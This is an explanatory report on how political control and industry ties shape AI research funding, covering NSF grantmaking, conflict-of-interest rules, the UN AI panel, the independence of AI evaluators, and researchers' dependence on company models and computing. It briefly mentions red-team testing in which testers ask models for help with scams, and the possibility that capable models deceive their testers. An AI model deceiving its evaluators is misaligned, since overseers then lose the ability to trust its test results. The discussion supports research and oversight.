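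NSF still lacks an independent leader, despite the Senate's resistance. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *Science Policy This Week* (2026) reports that Brian Stone, the acting director, plans to retire in December. If the Senate has not confirmed O'Neill by 1 January, the agency's leaders will be "working closely with the White House" to find the next acting director, according to a staff memo quoted in *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit* (Zhang, 2026).

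The administration has also proposed closing NSF's social science directorate, which funds research on how people make decisions, how laws work in practice and how new technologies affect society. The directorate also helped to run the fairness programme with Amazon. Without it, NSF would have no obvious place to fund research on many questions about AI and values. Computing officials could still fund such work, but judging by the fairness programme's requirements, they would probably ask for computational innovation.

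### The 2025 order on grantmaking

President Trump's executive order of 7 August 2025, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, gave political appointees a formal role at several stages of a grant and is the basis for the political check on NSF's conference grants described earlier. Each agency head must name a senior appointee to set up a process for reviewing new calls for proposals and individual awards. Awards must, where relevant, "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities".

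The order still lets agencies use peer review, but only as advice. Appointees must use their own judgement and may not treat reviewers' recommendations as binding in practice or let them be "routinely deferred to". The order also directs agencies to write grant terms that let them end an award early if it no longer fits their priorities.

NSF's programme officers could already turn down a top-rated proposal, but they had to explain the decision to other scientists. Under the order, a political appointee can reject the same proposal because its subject does not serve the president's policies, or keep the subject out of the call for proposals.

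The order looks likely to put some AI research at risk. For example, its ban on awards that promote racial preferences might lead one appointee to reject a study of whether a lending algorithm treats racial groups differently. Another might see the same study as a way to detect illegal discrimination. Researchers who can't predict which view will prevail may choose a topic less likely to be denied funding.

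A critic of industry influence might welcome the order's instruction to spread grants among many recipients instead of a group of repeat winners. This could weaken the selection effect if officials applied it fairly, but the order lets the same few appointees decide what counts as fair.

### Political control and industry capture

The changes at NSF are well documented as political control, but they would count as industry capture only if companies had knowingly pushed for them and the push had plausibly made a difference. No public evidence shows that AI companies asked the administration to dismiss the board, weaken peer review or close the social science directorate. The administration had its own reasons, including a wish to cut spending. It twice proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half, which would also have reduced the supply of trained researchers AI companies depend on.

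The administration has also acted against AI companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). An administration that would do this to one leading AI company is not simply working for the industry, though it may still favour other companies.

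AI companies have a more direct route to the president through the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The first 13 members, announced by the White House in March 2026, came overwhelmingly from business. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which builds AI models. Jensen Huang and Lisa Su run Nvidia and AMD, which make the chips that AI systems need. Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle and Michael Dell of Dell Technologies come from companies that sell cloud computing or servers. Sergey Brin co-founded Google, and Marc Andreessen invests in AI start-ups. The list did not include the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic or any social scientists.

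The council advises on policy and awards no grants, and its members have knowledge that a government would want when planning research on chips or computing. But they give their advice before anyone has written a call for proposals, the stage at which companies have had the most success in influencing research. A council with these members could sincerely conclude that the country needs more research on making AI faster, more reliable and more widely used, without any member seeing a reason to study whether people should use it less.

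Several kinds of evidence could connect this political control to industry capture. One is a letter, email or meeting record in which a company asked for a particular appointment, dismissal or change to a funding call. Another is a council recommendation that NSF adopted in a company's wording, much as the dental institute adopted wording from the sugar industry's report. Award data would satisfy the second part of the capture test if they showed that appointees repeatedly blocked well-reviewed proposals on the harms of AI products while approving alignment and engineering proposals with similar scores. Investigators would still need to show that companies had sought this outcome.

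Political control can make industry capture easier even if companies did not help create that control. A company that wanted to keep a topic out of NSF's calls once had to contend with a board, advisory committees, programme staff and reviewers, any of whom might object or tell a journalist. It may now need to persuade only one or two appointees. This concentration of power would also let an appointee hostile to AI companies turn the agenda against them.

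### What conflict rules require

Conflict-of-interest rules usually require people to declare certain ties, and someone else then decides how to handle them. The person may continue with the tie made public, withdraw from a particular decision (recusal), or leave the committee or project altogether (exclusion). Rules differ considerably in which ties they cover.

The main US rule for health research, which the government tightened in 2011, covers researchers who apply for NIH grants. They must tell their university about any financial interest related to their work above a threshold, which for a listed company is $5,000 in the past year's pay and current shareholdings combined. For an unlisted company, they must report more than $5,000 in pay or any shares. The university then decides whether the interest could directly and significantly affect how the researcher designs, conducts or reports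 the study. If so, it must manage the conflict, for example by appointing an independent monitor, changing the research plan or removing the researcher.

NSF's reviewer rules mainly cover ties to applicants. A reviewer normally cannot assess a proposal from a university where they work, consult or recently received an honorarium. The same applies to proposals from their former doctoral students and from anyone they have written a paper with in the past four years. Reviewers must also declare any other relationship that a reasonable person might think would affect their judgement.

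The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, has stricter rules for its outside experts. It publishes their declarations of interests in a searchable database. People who currently work for a drug company or own shares in one cannot sit on its scientific committees, and people with most other industry ties, such as consultancies, face restrictions for three years after the tie ends. If the agency needs a conflicted expert's knowledge, that person can still answer questions as an expert witness but takes no part in the decision.

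| Rule | Who declares, and to whom | Main ties that count | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health research | Researchers, to their university | More than $5,000 from a listed company, or any shares in an unlisted one | Management of the conflict, up to removal from the project |
| NSF reviewers | Reviewers, to NSF staff | Jobs, payments or shares at the applicant's institution, and recent collaboration with the applicant | Recusal from that proposal |
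| European Medicines Agency | Outside experts, to the agency and the public | Current jobs or shares in the drug industry, and most other ties from the past three years | Exclusion or a restricted role |

Suppose a psychologist wants an NIH grant to test whether a chatbot helps people with depression. If the chatbot's maker paid her $8,000 for advice last year, she has to declare it. If the maker instead gave her university $500,000 for research in her laboratory, she generally would not have to declare it, because she did not receive the money personally, even though it probably matters more to her career. Company grants, free computing and access to models are among the most common ties in AI research, and a rule based on personal income misses most of them.

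Suppose NSF asks a computer scientist who consults for an AI company to review a proposal to study emotional dependence on chatbots. The reviewer has no connection to the applicant's university, so none of the specific tests in NSF's rules applies, but the company might prefer that nobody did the study. Only the general question of whether a reasonable person would doubt the reviewer's impartiality covers this tie, and it depends on the reviewer thinking to mention it.

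Neither American rule deals well with agenda bias. The health rule covers interests that could distort a study, but not their influence on the choice of what to study. A criminal law that bars federal officials from matters affecting their own finances has a similar gap. It covers "particular matters", such as an award or contract, but not broad policy choices that affect a large and varied group of people. An official who owns shares in an AI company may therefore have to step aside from a grant to that company but still be free to help decide that the country should spend more on AI and less on sociology.

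Even strict conflict-of-interest rules usually check one decision at a time. Kahl (2026) uses the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as an example in a newsletter article, *One Expert, Many Seats*, but stresses that the article makes no allegation against him. In 2025 the UK government gave notice of a £720,000 non-competitive contract for Mila, the institute Bengio founded, to support an AI safety report that he chaired. Officials prepared a conflict assessment, as British procurement law requires, but did not publish it. A minister later told the House of Lords that the Alignment Project's advisers, who include Bengio, have no role in choosing which proposals win. Each arrangement may have been properly managed, but nobody has shown that any institution considered how his roles affected one another.

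### Whether disclosure reduces bias

All these rules start by requiring people to declare conflicts of interest, and in practice many go no further. Experiments suggest that people who learn of a conflict often don't adjust for it correctly, so declaration alone may not be enough.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on disclosure. People estimated the value of coins in a jar that they had seen only briefly from a distance, with advice from someone who had examined it closely. When advisers earned more for accurate estimates, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for high estimates, they suggested about $20 if this incentive was undisclosed and about $24 if it was disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice after disclosure, but not by enough to cancel the extra exaggeration.

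Disclosing a conflict of interest may make advice more biased through moral licensing, in which people who have been honest about a conflict feel freer to act on it. Advisers may also exaggerate because they expect others to discount what they say. Either could happen on a grants panel. For example, a reviewer who has disclosed a consultancy with an AI company might argue harder for a topic the company favours, believing that colleagues will discount the argument.

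Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found in *The Burden of Disclosure* that people trusted an adviser less after learning of a conflict but sometimes felt more obliged to follow the advice, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. A funder could apply this cheaply by having staff read out reviewers' interests and by collecting scores in secret.

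Peer reviewers may ignore disclosures. *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial at a medical journal with 1,480 submitted papers. Some reviewers received the authors' conflict declarations and others did not, and the two groups gave the papers almost the same scores. The conflicts may not have harmed those papers, but the result gives little support to the idea that reviewers will correct for a conflict once they know about it.

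Doctors, by contrast, did react to disclosure in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012). They were less willing to prescribe a hypothetical drug if a company had funded its trial, even when the trial was rigorous. So disclosure can also lead people to distrust good research, which is a drawback if that research is on AI safety.

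Disclosure rules can lead people to avoid conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an arrangement that created a conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to turn the arrangement down, and they gave less biased advice as a result. Disclosure may therefore work best for people who can easily refuse a company's money. Many AI researchers can't, because they have few other ways to pay for large experiments.

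Most of these studies used small payments and strangers who would never meet again, whereas reviewers have reputations to protect. They also tested disclosure to someone who had to decide how far to trust the advice. Disclosure to an official who can remove the adviser is a different safeguard, so the experiments are not evidence against it. That safeguard still depends on honest declarations, and in the social media research discussed earlier, most papers with industry ties did not disclose those ties.

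### The UN's scientific panel on AI

A dispute about a new United Nations panel shows how hard it is to apply these rules to AI. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects each year. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the 40 members came from more than 2,600 applicants, serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. The UN does not review or approve their findings.

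Governments widely agreed that the UN's AI panel should be independent of big technology companies, but they wrote few rules to ensure this. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that negotiators could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution, so the panel had to write its own procedures. By contrast, all member governments of the UN's climate panel meet to set its conflict-of-interest policy. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, also notes that four of the AI panel's 40 experts work mainly for big American technology firms.

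The United Nations' *Panel Members* publicly identifies members who work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, as well as a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank. Conflicts can also come from outside industry. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that when the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

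Tucker and colleagues of Umeå University in Sweden wrote in July 2026 that the preliminary report listed the panel's donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amount or conditions of each donation. They added that the panel had not published its members' declarations, but cautioned that "this is not evidence of capture".

Tucker and colleagues were also concerned about the panel's agenda. The panel's report emphasised the most advanced AI and catastrophic risks, and gave much less attention to inequality and other harms from systems already in use. This matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Tucker and colleagues did not question those members' integrity, and the emphasis may well reflect a reasonable view that catastrophic risks deserve priority. But because the panel had not explained how it chose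 and ranked topics, readers could not tell whether the emphasis came from considered judgement or from who happened to be on the panel.

Ahmed (2026) reported in September 2026 that the panel had close ties to donors who had helped to finance OpenAI and Anthropic. The article, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, appeared in the British news outlet Byline Times. As its headline indicates, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest, but this need not mean that anyone broke a rule. Kahl writes that the UN had assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. An institution that screens 40 AI experts should expect to find some conflicts, and reporting none would probably mean it had not looked carefully.

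The ties that Ahmed reported are also less direct than a job at Meta. If a philanthropist owns part of an AI company and gives money to a researcher's institute, the researcher gains nothing when the company's shares rise. But a researcher who wants another grant may hesitate to propose work that would seriously damage the donor's investment. Or the donor may have invested in the company and funded the institute out of the same concern about AI safety, and may welcome criticism. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from a list of ties, and the $5,000 test for personal income would not cover the tie at all.

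Publishing the declarations and the agreed recusals would help more than a general assurance that members are impartial. Outsiders could then check, for instance, whether a Google DeepMind employee had drafted the passage on Google's products. Tucker and colleagues want recusal rules, a standing committee on conflicts and some attention to balance within each writing team. They also ask the panel to publish how it selects its priorities. This would address a risk that recusal cannot, because even if every member stepped aside from decisions about their own funders, the panel could still neglect a subject that none of them studies.

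### Independent evaluators of AI

Governments and companies increasingly rely on outside groups to test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 such research organisations, published an open letter on "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside AI companies somewhat like government inspectors in nuclear power stations. The forum called for these evaluators to be "meaningfully independent" of the companies.

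Joe Bak-Coleman, who co-wrote the studies of industry ties in social media research, doubts that the forum's members qualify. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the connections among AI companies, their investors, charities and evaluators. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluation groups, and staff move among all of them. For example, the head of Guidelight, a member organisation, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran an AI programme at a philanthropic fund. Bak-Coleman acknowledges a few exceptions among the forum's members.

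Bak-Coleman then applies a test from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do and belongs to the forum. Under METR's conflict policy, staff must record the full details of any potential conflict and of how the people involved contributed to an assessment. The test is whether publishing all this would leave "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" with "materially less trust" in the result. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and that a charity funded by oil investors paid for the inspectors. He thinks most people would not call those inspectors independent.

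METR's test suits AI better than a financial threshold because it can cover a former job, a friendship or a donor's investments. It also makes the evaluator consider how things look to outsiders. But METR's own staff have to imagine the reasonable person, and they may imagine someone much like themselves. A panel of outsiders, including people who distrust the AI industry and people who distrust its critics, could apply the test more credibly.

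Evaluators have a reasonable defence. METR has said in the past that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Former company employees often know where to look for problems, and some left because they thought their employer was careless. Bak-Coleman expects evaluators to reply that donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs or changed their minds. He says he objects to the structure and to how the public will see it, not to any individual's motives.

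His map is good evidence that the evaluators and the companies belong to the same social and financial network, but it does not show that any evaluator softened a finding. The oil comparison also leaves out that many of the network's donors give money because they fear advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they may want harsh evaluations. If the network biases evaluators, it is more likely to affect what they test for than to soften their findings. Groups funded by people worried about catastrophe will probably look for models that deceive their developers or help to make weapons before they look for chatbots that exploit lonely users. Bak-Coleman has his own view of the catastrophic risk, and calls the claim that AI is about to destroy humanity a crank one.

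Researchers could check whether evaluators go easy on companies by giving the same model to teams with and without industry ties and comparing their findings. To check for a biased agenda, they would instead have to compare what the evaluators choose to test with a list of harms that other people had drawn up.

### The cost of excluding experts

The simplest response is to exclude anyone with a tie to the industry. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of civil society groups, recommended a similar rule for the UN panel that would exclude industry-backed participants but still allow consultation with the private sector. How much expertise such a rule would exclude depends on which ties it counts.

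The UN's list of panel members gives a rough idea of how many people a ban on industry ties would exclude. A ban on current employees of large companies would remove five of the 40 members, four at American technology firms and one at Sberbank. Extending the ban to people who currently help run smaller technology businesses would remove at least three more. Including people whose biographies say they founded an AI or cloud computing company, including past founders, would bring the total to 11. The panel would lose over a quarter of its members, but the UN had more than 2,600 applicants from whom to replace them.

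A rule that also counted research grants would exclude far more people. It could exclude most of the technical experts if panel members resemble the computer science academics discussed earlier, most of whom had at some time worked for a big technology company or received money from one. A time limit would soften the rule, as would treating a small grant from ten years ago less strictly than a current salary.

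Strict exclusion could also bias the agenda. Industry ties are probably more common among people who build AI models than among lawyers or sociologists, so a ban would change a panel's mix of expertise as well as its independence. A panel with few machine learning experts might overlook a technical danger or recommend research that nobody could carry out. The ban would also remove some people who study questions about values, such as Maximilian Nickel, the Meta employee on the UN panel, who leads research on alignment and the democratic governance of advanced AI.

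The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise before governments had settled the panel's design. Each working group could include at most three experts with industry ties, and industry and civil society would have separate advisory councils. The cap would let industry experts inform a group without outvoting it, but only in a large enough group. Three members would be a majority in a group of five, so limiting the proportion of industry experts would be safer than setting a fixed number.

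A public funder could apply stricter conflict-of-interest rules when it sets research priorities and writes calls than when it reviews proposals. It has little reason to let current company employees vote on priorities or the wording of a call, because a biased choice there affects every later proposal and usually leaves no trace. It could still question them in public as expert witnesses, as the European Medicines Agency does. At the review stage, recusal from particular proposals may be enough, if reviewers have to declare ties to companies that a study could hurt as well as to the applicant's university. Reviewers with old or minor ties could stay, as long as the panel also included people with none.

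## Dependence on company models, data and computing power

Researchers who win public grants may still need a company's permission to do their research, even when conflict-of-interest rules keep the company's employees off the grants panel. Suppose a psychologist wins a fully public grant to study whether a chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it. She needs access to the model behind the chatbot, records of how people use it, and enough computing power to analyse them. The chatbot's maker controls the model and the records, and can refuse to share either.

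Heiss and Freiling see no direct equivalent of this dependence in the food and drug industries, where scientists can often produce their own data. The dental institute, for example, did not need a sugar company's consent to feed sucrose to hamsters. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that universities cannot keep up with companies in building advanced AI and should concentrate on judging and checking research instead. But academics cannot check a model properly if its owner controls what they can see.

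### Computing power

A researcher who only queries a company's model needs little computing power, because the company runs the model. She needs far more to train models herself, for example to test whether a new training method makes them more honest. She may also have to repeat each training run several times to rule out chance.

Academics began to fall behind industry around 2012, when graphics chips made deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, much more effective. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and estimated how many papers firms and universities would have published without that change. The largest technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than expected, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more, while universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer.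 Ahmed and Wahed attribute the gap partly to computing power, though the firms also had more data and could pay higher salaries.

#### The National AI Research Resource

NSF launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 to give American researchers and teachers free computing time, models and data. According to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*, 11 federal agencies and 25 private partners contributed to the two-year pilot. NSF's list of partners included Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Palantir, along with non-profits such as EleutherAI.

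Microsoft gave $20 million in cloud computing credits, and Nvidia gave $30 million in support, mostly computing time. Some companies also chose which research topics to support. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and effects on society, while Anthropic offered ten climate change researchers access to its Claude model. A psychologist studying chatbot dependence could have applied for OpenAI's credits but not for access to Claude.

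Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, describe how the pilot allocates its resources:

1. A researcher submits a request of up to three pages, at any time of year.
2. At least two reviewers assess it for readiness, feasibility and fit with NAIRR's focus areas, among other things.
3. A committee matches the successful requests to particular computers or services. Every provider has a representative on this committee, including the companies.
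4. Researchers hear the result within three months. They have a year to use what they get, and must make the products of their research openly available.

Companies take part after the reviewers have made their selection, which is better than taking part before it. But a company representative could still learn that a critic wants to use the company's model. Researchers who ask only for government-funded resources, such as a supercomputer, can hide their requests from the non-government partners. This doesn't protect a critic who needs the company's own model.

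NAIRR's priorities have also changed. The NAIRR Pilot's first call emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". By January 2026, most of the focus areas concerned using AI to speed up science, building open-source tools or training students. A single focus area covered interpretability (understanding how a model works inside), security and trust, along with methods for scientific discovery. The change matches the current administration's interest in AI for science, and there is no public evidence that a donor asked for it.

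Donated computing can also run out. In January 2026 NAIRR listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause", without giving a reason, while Microsoft's and IBM's remained available. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* had warned that resources might leave the pilot once researchers had claimed everything a donor had promised, so the three companies may simply have met their commitments. Nvidia has much less say over chips it has sold than over computing time it donates, and the federally supported machines on the same list had about 1,360 of its H100-generation chips across five centres.

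The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), but NSF is now turning it into a permanent service. In September, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center*). By then the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. The award pays for coordination, training and a website where researchers apply, so NAIRR will still rely on agencies and companies for computing power. MeriTalk reported that senators from both parties had reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish NAIRR in law.

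#### Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI

NSF is also paying for models that researchers can keep. In August 2025 the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia to build open models for science (Ai2, 2025). *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models*, on CPS-VO, a site for engineering researchers, describes Nvidia's share as technology, resources and expertise. Ai2 had a new cluster of Nvidia machines running by May 2026.

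Ai2 publishes its models' training data and methods as well as the finished models, which allows some research that is impossible on a closed model. In Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), Yuan He, formerly of the University of Oxford, credits the institute's Olmo model with making one such study possible. He and his colleagues needed the training data to examine how often a name appears in it and how that affects the way a model handles equivalent facts.

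Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when more people build and run AI models. It has less reason than a chatbot company to fear a study of chatbot dependence, but it has good reason to favour research that uses a lot of computing power. The partnership's first goals are to discover new materials, predict what proteins do and correct weaknesses in language models. No public evidence shows that Nvidia chose these goals, and the government had its own reasons for them, since NSF linked the partnership to the White House's AI Action Plan.

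A project can lose its researchers even when a public grant has secured its computers. In March 2026 Microsoft hired several of Ai2's leaders, including Hanna Hajishirzi, a leader of the NSF project, and Ali Farhadi, Ai2's former chief executive (GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*). People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that Ai2's main philanthropic backer was expected to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. Ai2's interim chief executive said the remaining team could carry on the work. Microsoft had obvious commercial reasons to hire these researchers, but their departure shows how hard it is for a non-profit to sustain an alternative to company models.

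### Access to models

The access a safety study needs depends on its question. A researcher can test whether a model gives bad medical advice by sending it questions through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. She may need the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, to find out why it gives that advice. She would need earlier versions that the public never saw to check whether the company fixed a problem before release. If the model is closed, its developer controls all three kinds of access.

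OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that give researchers free or early access to their models. OpenAI sets out its terms in its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and *Early Access Terms* (2024), and Anthropic sets out its terms on its help pages.

| Programme | What researchers get | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year | Public models only; the project must fit OpenAI's research priorities |
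| OpenAI early access, December 2024 | Models not yet released, including o3-mini | Safety research only; OpenAI may end access without notice |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Free credits for safety and alignment research | Public models only |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Free credits for scientific topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Public models only |

OpenAI's early access terms did not require researchers to submit their papers for approval or give the company feedback. Unlike NSF's programme with Amazon, which required prompt publication, they also did not guarantee a right to publish. A researcher who found something embarrassing could publish it and then lose access before doing a follow-up study. The terms also barred researchers from using the model's answers to train another model. OpenAI has a commercial reason for this rule, since competitors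 could otherwise copy its work cheaply, but the rule also prevents experiments on whether one model's undesirable behaviour passes to another trained on its answers.

Safety testing creates another difficulty because testers often have to make the same requests a criminal would, such as asking a model to help write a scam, to learn whether it will comply. OpenAI's usage policy still applies to researchers in its access programme, though they can appeal if they think the company has suspended them by mistake. Anthropic likewise does not exempt scientists in its AI for Science programme from its rules. According to its *Usage Policy*, however, the company may adjust safeguards for approved users in certain fields, such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

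#### Safe harbours for testers

Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to promise not to sue safety researchers or suspend their accounts for breaking company rules in good faith. They worried that, without these promises, companies would favour researchers who shared the companies' values. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the same work, called the companies' practices "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome". Researchers either waited for access programmes that did not respond or risked losing their accounts.

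HackerOne, which runs schemes for reporting security flaws, has published a standard promise that companies can now adopt, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith research and to waive, to a limited extent, any terms of service that would restrict such research. The promise covers only the company's own systems and only research reported while the scheme is active. Legislators could make such protection compulsory, which would matter most to researchers whom a company dislikes.

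Even a compulsory safe harbour would protect only the tests that researchers can run. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a paper addressed to a leading AI conference, gives the example of a company reporting a "low risk to critical infrastructure". To judge this claim, outsiders would need to know what the company tested, how it scored the results and who did the testing. The paper finds that companies typically describe their methods vaguely, use only their own testers and allow no independent access.

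Companies also have good reasons to restrict access, since a model that helps a researcher find security flaws could help an attacker do the same. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes narrowing access as a model's capability and potential for harm increase, with the strongest models open only to vetted organisations. This is sensible as a security measure, but if companies do the vetting, they choose who examines them. A public body could instead vet researchers for security without restricting what they study.

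### Data on how people use AI

A study of users' dependence on a chatbot needs to track how they use it over months. Ideally, researchers would also change the product for a random group of users and compare them with the rest, because heavy use may result from loneliness rather than cause it. Outside researchers can survey people or ask volunteers to share their conversations, but only the company can change the product or see how everyone uses it. This limited access may partly explain the shortage of papers on deployment-stage risk.

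Social media researchers have dealt with this problem for years. Meta can deny or withdraw access to its research tools, and in July 2021 it removed the accounts of misinformation researchers who were collecting political advertisements without its permission (*The Social Media Industry as a Commercial Determinant of Health*). Researchers cannot pass on some of the data it does share. *Decriminalizing same-sex relationships and its impact on social media discussions in Asia* used Facebook and Instagram posts from Meta's research library, but its authors do not redistribute them, so anyone who wants to check the results has to apply to Meta for the posts.

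#### The 2020 election studies

The best-documented partnership of this kind examined how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team. The founders of Social Science One, which builds research partnerships with companies, had recommended them to Meta (Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram Impact Democratic Processes*). Stroud and Tucker chose 15 more academics, who worked with dozens of Meta employees.

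Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. Tucker told Kurt Wagner (2020), a Bloomberg reporter, that this was "crucial to our independence". An outside academic led each paper and had the final say over what it reported. The teams registered their plans in advance, and Meta agreed not to require approval before publication.

The teams also appointed an outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who spent more than 500 hours in their meetings. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he told Hendrix (2023) how Meta and the academics divided control. The academics chose the methods and interpreted the results, but they could not handle the raw data because they had declined to become temporary Meta employees. Meta's staff ran the analyses, while the academics checked the code and sometimes watched on a shared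 screen. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds.

One of the first papers, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reports an experiment that such access made possible. For three months around the election, Meta reduced content from politically like-minded sources from about 54% of some users' feeds to 36%. Among more than 23,000 people who completed the surveys, the change had no measurable effect on the eight main indicators of political attitudes, including hostility to the other party. The researchers cautioned that a three-month experiment could not show the effects of using Facebook for years.

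Wagner concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission". By this he meant that the academics were free to work as they wished only within limits that Meta had agreed to. He gave several examples:

- **New designs.** Some academics wanted to invent changes to Facebook that might reduce polarisation. Meta would let them test only settings that already existed.
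- **Missing data.** Meta told one team that it could not have data on who follows whom. After a journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team was using network data of a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what they knew.
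- **The order of papers.** Meta's researchers suggested finishing the experiments first, and had told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. But experiments were also the quickest to analyse, and the academics agreed.

The first four papers produced headlines that suited Meta. Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, wrote that they added to evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought parts of Clegg's statement went beyond the findings. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers appeared, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected.

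Meta's control of the product caused another problem. According to University College Dublin, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's news feed from about the start of November 2020 to make untrustworthy election news less visible. One of the experiments was comparing the usual feed with a chronological one at the time, so for part of that experiment the "usual" feed showed less untrustworthy news than it normally would. Heiss and Freiling note that the researchers acknowledged the changes could have affected the results.

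#### The researchers' defence

The project's defenders have a good case. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media and Democracy* (2023) stressed that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". The Columbia Journalism Review reported Wagner's finding that Meta had supplied nearly all the data the academics requested and had not tried to influence the research. Some of the academics were long-standing critics of Meta. In *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023), Tucker told Times Higher Education that the results showed the value of making platforms' data available to outsiders.

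Wagner agreed that the academics could not have written these papers without Meta. He found no proof that the company had distorted a result, but he thought it had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced their independence, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The ban on new designs is the clearest case of agenda bias. The academics could study whether changing Facebook's existing settings would reduce polarisation, but not whether a better design would. An AI company could similarly let outsiders study its chatbot's memory feature but forbid them to test a version that encourages people to log off.

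### The case for working with companies

Some safety questions can be studied only on the strongest models. If models can deceive their testers only above a certain level of ability, research on weaker models will not reveal it. Companies have the strongest models first and know the most about how they built them. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists UK AISI, its American counterpart and METR among the outside organisations that have tested the company's models. If public researchers refused all such partnerships, only the companies' own staff would do this work.

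Some AI research does not need a company's models, data or computing power. A study of how a new training method affects honesty can often use an open model, and a study of how people feel after using a chatbot may need only volunteers and a survey. Funders should reserve partnerships with companies for research that depends on something only the company has.

### Ways to reduce the dependence

Researchers can do many studies on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, without the developer's permission. The developer cannot suspend a researcher's account, read her questions or take back a copy she already has. But open models may be less capable than the best closed ones, because training at the largest scale is so expensive. Ai2's board chair acknowledged to GeekWire that competing with the technology giants at that scale had become extraordinarily difficult.

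A lag of a few months would matter little to most academic projects, which take longer than that to get from proposal to publication, but it would matter more to anyone who wants to warn the public about a new danger before it spreads. Open weights also don't help much with research on a particular closed product. A downloaded model lacks that product's safeguards and its millions of users, so researchers cannot use it to study how people behave with the product. Companies also make many of the best open models and could stop releasing new ones.

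Public computing helps researchers use open models, the largest of which need many chips to run. NAIRR could treat company donations as extra capacity and keep enough public computing in reserve to finish every project it approves. Researchers would still need either a company's agreement or a legal right to access its closed models and usage records.

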